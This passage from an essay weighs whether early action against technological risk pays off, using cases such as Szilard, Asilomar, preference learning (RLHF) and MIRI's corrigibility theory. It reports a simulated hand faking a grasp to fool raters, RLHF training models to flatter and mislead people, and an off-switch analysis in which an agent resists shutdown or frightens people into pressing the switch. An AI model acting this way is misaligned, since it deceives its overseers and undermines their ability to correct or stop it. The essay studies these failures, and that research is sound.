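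By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Planners therefore can't correct for forecasting errors by assuming that all technology will arrive sooner than forecast, or that all of it will arrive later.

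Individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the trend, although the median of their forecasts was clearly better than the typical individual's. People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no relationship to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Accuracy about 2025 therefore doesn't yet show whom to believe about the distant future. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

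Together, the studies suggest that informed people can sometimes identify plausible dangers decades ahead but are poor at predicting how fast a technology will develop. This record gives more support to projects that need only a good list of dangers than to projects that need an accurate date.

### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

In 1933, the year he moved from Germany to London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes an atom releases more neutrons, which strike more atoms. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected cases of early action against risks, records that he had patented the idea and anticipated its use in explosives by 1934. By 1936 he had got the British government to accept the patent and keep it secret. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, about eleven years after he had anticipated such a weapon.

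Katja Grace investigated the story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on AI risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she wanted to know whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk, as people had claimed. Grace asked Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how a patent was meant to help, since patents usually make ideas public (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

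Szilard's patent seems to have changed very little. Nobody yet knew of an element that would sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so there was little to keep secret, and the patent didn't lead the British armed forces to start a research programme. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* adds that Szilard was later glad not to have begun searching for the reaction in Britain, because success might have let Germany build a bomb first.

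Szilard's later efforts achieved more. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and early in 1939 he asked physicists in America and France to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused, and his laboratory's refusal was enough to break the agreement. That spring his group published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Several governments, including Germany's, soon began to take uranium seriously.

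The physicists tried again in 1940 to keep results secret, this time with the cooperation of American journals, and withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. Graphite usually contains traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons. The Nuclear Museum credits Szilard with helping to identify and deal with that impurity. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

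This is the effect of the secrecy most likely to be real, but its size is uncertain. Some German scientists suspected the impurity, the army thought pure graphite would cost too much, and the German programme was far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also had a drawback. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

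Szilard is best known for persuading Einstein to warn President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany might be working on a bomb. Physics World says the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb. But progress was slow. Roosevelt's first committee had very little money, and a British study in 1941 probably did more to speed up the work. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the United States used its own against Japan despite Szilard's opposition.

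Almost everything Szilard changed came from his work in 1939 and afterwards, when the danger was about six years away and everyone could see what material it involved. His foresight in 1934 accomplished little directly. It may still have mattered that he had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, because he understood within weeks what fission meant and knew whom to approach. That would be a benefit of preparation, of the kind Ord calls self-improvement, more than of early action on the problem.

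### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, almost all of them did.

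About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger of the experiment. Riskier work would require better physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded.

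The feared epidemics never came. That alone could mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was small. But the Institutes began relaxing the rules within a few years, scientists did far more of the work, and there was still no disaster, so most of the original fears were probably exaggerated. The caution paused research for about seven months and slowed some cancer research for a few years. That was reasonable in 1975, when nobody could rule out a much worse result.

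Asilomar is weaker evidence for the value of planning far ahead than its fame suggests. Biologists had already shown that the technique worked, and the experiments that worried them were months away at most. Someone who ignored everything more than two years ahead could have signed Berg's letter. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, begins with how similar the case was to preparations for AI, but the time horizons were quite different. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out the questions that would matter later.

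Its effects, however, lasted for decades. The guidelines still exist in a revised form, and so does some of the thinking behind them. An organiser of discussions at a later biotechnology meeting writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 approach basically equated safety with keeping organisms physically contained. That was sensible for the problem of 1975, but it makes no sense for a crop or a pollution-eating microbe that people mean to release, and later regulators had to unlearn the habit.

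Scientists have also rarely repeated the process. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines it as researchers calling for a moratorium on their own work until a meeting can sort out the issues. Based on a quick look, it counts at least two cases and several other possible ones.

### Learning from human preferences

The clearest example of early AI safety research that people later used is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and four colleagues published in June 2017. They worked with simulated robots and video games. At the time, researchers usually trained systems for such tasks by giving them a score to maximise, but it is very hard to write a formula for most of what people want. Christiano and his colleagues instead had the system learn the score from people's choices.

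A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score, a or b, and predicts:

chance that the person prefers the first clip = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

If two clips have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the first clip scores one point more, and to 95 per cent if it scores three points more. The system practises until it earns higher predicted scores, people compare some new clips, and the cycle repeats. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

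The researchers also saw the method fail. They wanted a simulated hand to grasp a ball, but people rewarded what looked right to them, so the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020. In early 2022 they reported on InstructGPT, which they had trained this way to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by similar methods and released it in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the first paper.

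A funder in 2017 who counted only effects within two years would have seen some games and simulated robots, and missed nearly all of the practical use. But the researchers had results well before five years had passed, because each project took perhaps a year or two and ended in something they could test. This combines planning far ahead with checking progress often, as described earlier.

### Did it make AI safer or mainly more profitable?

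The method improved the products. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks that called for using only a supplied text (21 per cent against 41). It also produced less toxic language when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased. Companies have since used the same kind of training to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests.

Critics on LessWrong and elsewhere objected that a language model that follows instructions is also much easier to sell. They argued that the method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped make ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT set off a rush of investment which left less time to solve harder safety problems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that cruder techniques would have fixed the most obvious faults nearly as well, so RLHF had a fairly small effect on the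 pace of AI. In his view, safety researchers needed to get the simple approach working before they could study where it fails and develop better ones.

His answer about cruder techniques also implies that the direct safety benefit was smaller. If other methods would have made chatbots almost as saleable, they would probably have made them almost as polite and truthful too. That leaves the benefit to later research, which is the hardest part to measure.

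Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the research lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point but raised it by 0.1 points for every month it brought advanced AI forward. The research then did good overall if it sped AI up by less than ten months, and harm if it sped it up by more. Nobody has measured how much the research reduced the risk or how much it added by speeding AI up, and the two sides of the dispute mostly disagree about the second. This is an example of the complex cluelessness discussed in the previous section.

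The evidence about the method's limits is stronger. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and training on these preferences teaches models to flatter. OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering after the company gave more weight to users' ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that the training could make people approve wrong answers more often without improving the model's performance on the task. The robot hand had shown the same weakness in 2017.

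In 2026 companies still commonly train models on preferences, though they often have AI systems supply the judgments and add tasks that a computer can mark. The method works best where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, so it helps least with systems that outperform the people judging them. Safety researchers worry most about those systems. Training on preferences also hasn't made companies confident in their newest systems, as their pauses in training this year show.

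### Early theory that has found less use

In the 2010s, MIRI's researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should behave, because they assumed people would need a sound theory before they built AI more capable than themselves. Their paper *Corrigibility* (2015) is about how to design an agent that lets people switch it off.

Suppose an agent expects 10 units of value if it keeps working and none if someone presses the off switch. It has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch. If its designers make being switched off worth 12 units, it has a reason to press the switch itself, or to frighten people into doing so. If they make both outcomes worth exactly 10, it won't interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the switch in working order or to build the same switch into any new agents it creates. None of the several solutions examined in the paper met all its requirements.

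*Logical Induction* (2016), also from MIRI, describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. The method solved a problem that had long interested theorists, but it is far too slow to run in practice.

Neither result has become a standard method for training AI. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that its main research push since 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities. Some of its ideas spread, however. AI companies now use the word "corrigibility" when they discuss how their models should behave, and researchers test whether models resist being switched off. Theorists had posed that problem and given it a vocabulary years before there was a model to test. The tests and training methods came mostly from people working on real systems.

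The comparison is somewhat unfair because the theory was meant for systems more capable than today's. Vladimir Nesov's argument that people could hand such research to AI systems has also not been settled. But someone who funded the theory in 2014 has seen few signs in twelve years of whether it will ever be useful, and can't easily tell whether it is succeeding slowly or failing. By contrast, funders of preference learning could see by the end of 2017 that it had taught a robot to do a backflip.

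The two programmes also fit Ord's point that specific solutions are the riskiest thing to work on early. The 2017 method remained useful because it didn't depend much on the details of the system. It needed a system that could learn from a score and a person who could compare two results, and it turned out to work well with language models.

### Early efforts that missed

The Swedish navy offers an extreme example of preparing for the wrong future. According to Farsight's *The prediction problem*, the navy planted more than 300,000 oaks on the island of Visingsö in 1830 to supply timber for warships. The trees were ready in the 1970s, as the planners had expected, but navies had long since changed to iron and steel.

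Early warnings about dangerous technology have also misjudged the risks. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described how tiny self-copying machines might run out of control and consume the living world, an idea later called "grey goo". In 2004 he co-wrote a paper explaining that useful manufacturing at such a small scale wouldn't need machines that copy themselves freely, so such an accident needn't be the main concern. By then the phrase was famous and had drawn attention away from more likely problems, such as deliberate misuse.

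In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Defenders could say that the company was practising for more dangerous models, and that convincing machine-written text did become a problem later. But many researchers thought the company wanted publicity, and people can be slower to believe a warning if an earlier one looked false.

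Some of these mistakes did much more harm than others, mainly because they were harder to reverse. The biologists lost some months and could relax their rules when the danger proved small. OpenAI could publish the model nine months later. The navy could not reverse its investment in oak when it needed steel, though it still owned a forest.

### What a few famous cases can support

Szilard's efforts and the Asilomar conference are famous because something came of them, and people are more likely to remember early efforts that succeeded than those that failed. Suppose five of 100 such efforts succeeded. If people remember 80 per cent of the successes and 2 per cent of the failures, they will know of four successes and about two failures. About two-thirds of the cases they can name will have succeeded, although the true rate is one in twenty. These figures are invented, but the bias is probably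 strong.

AI Impacts began a more systematic search for such efforts. It planned to assess how well each case fits, whether it succeeded, and what people could learn from it if it failed. Its page so far covers only the first question, so planners still have no success rate to use in their calculations.

It is even harder to say what would have happened otherwise, which is the question of contingency raised earlier. Joliot-Curie's results would have come out eventually no matter who asked for secrecy, since other laboratories were doing the same experiments. Researchers had tried to train machines on people's judgments for years before 2017, so somebody would probably have applied the idea to language models by the mid-2020s. If so, the paper brought the method forward by a few years at most. That could still be valuable if it meant safer training arrived before widespread use, but much less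 valuable than finding a method nobody else would have found.

Work on preference learning was still useful five years later, after the technology it was meant for had changed a great deal, so early technical work isn't always wasted. Szilard's patent shows that people can foresee a danger eleven years ahead and still be unable to do much about it at the time. We can't tell from either case how often a new project will succeed.

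Funders could collect better evidence from now on. Muehlhauser's employer planned to keep recording long-range forecasts about its own grants, with probabilities, so that it could learn from them later. A funder could also copy the study of land referendums described earlier, and compare projects that narrowly won a grant with similar ones that narrowly missed. She could check whether the rejected projects had found other money, or whether other people had produced the same results by 2036, to learn how much difference her early support had made.
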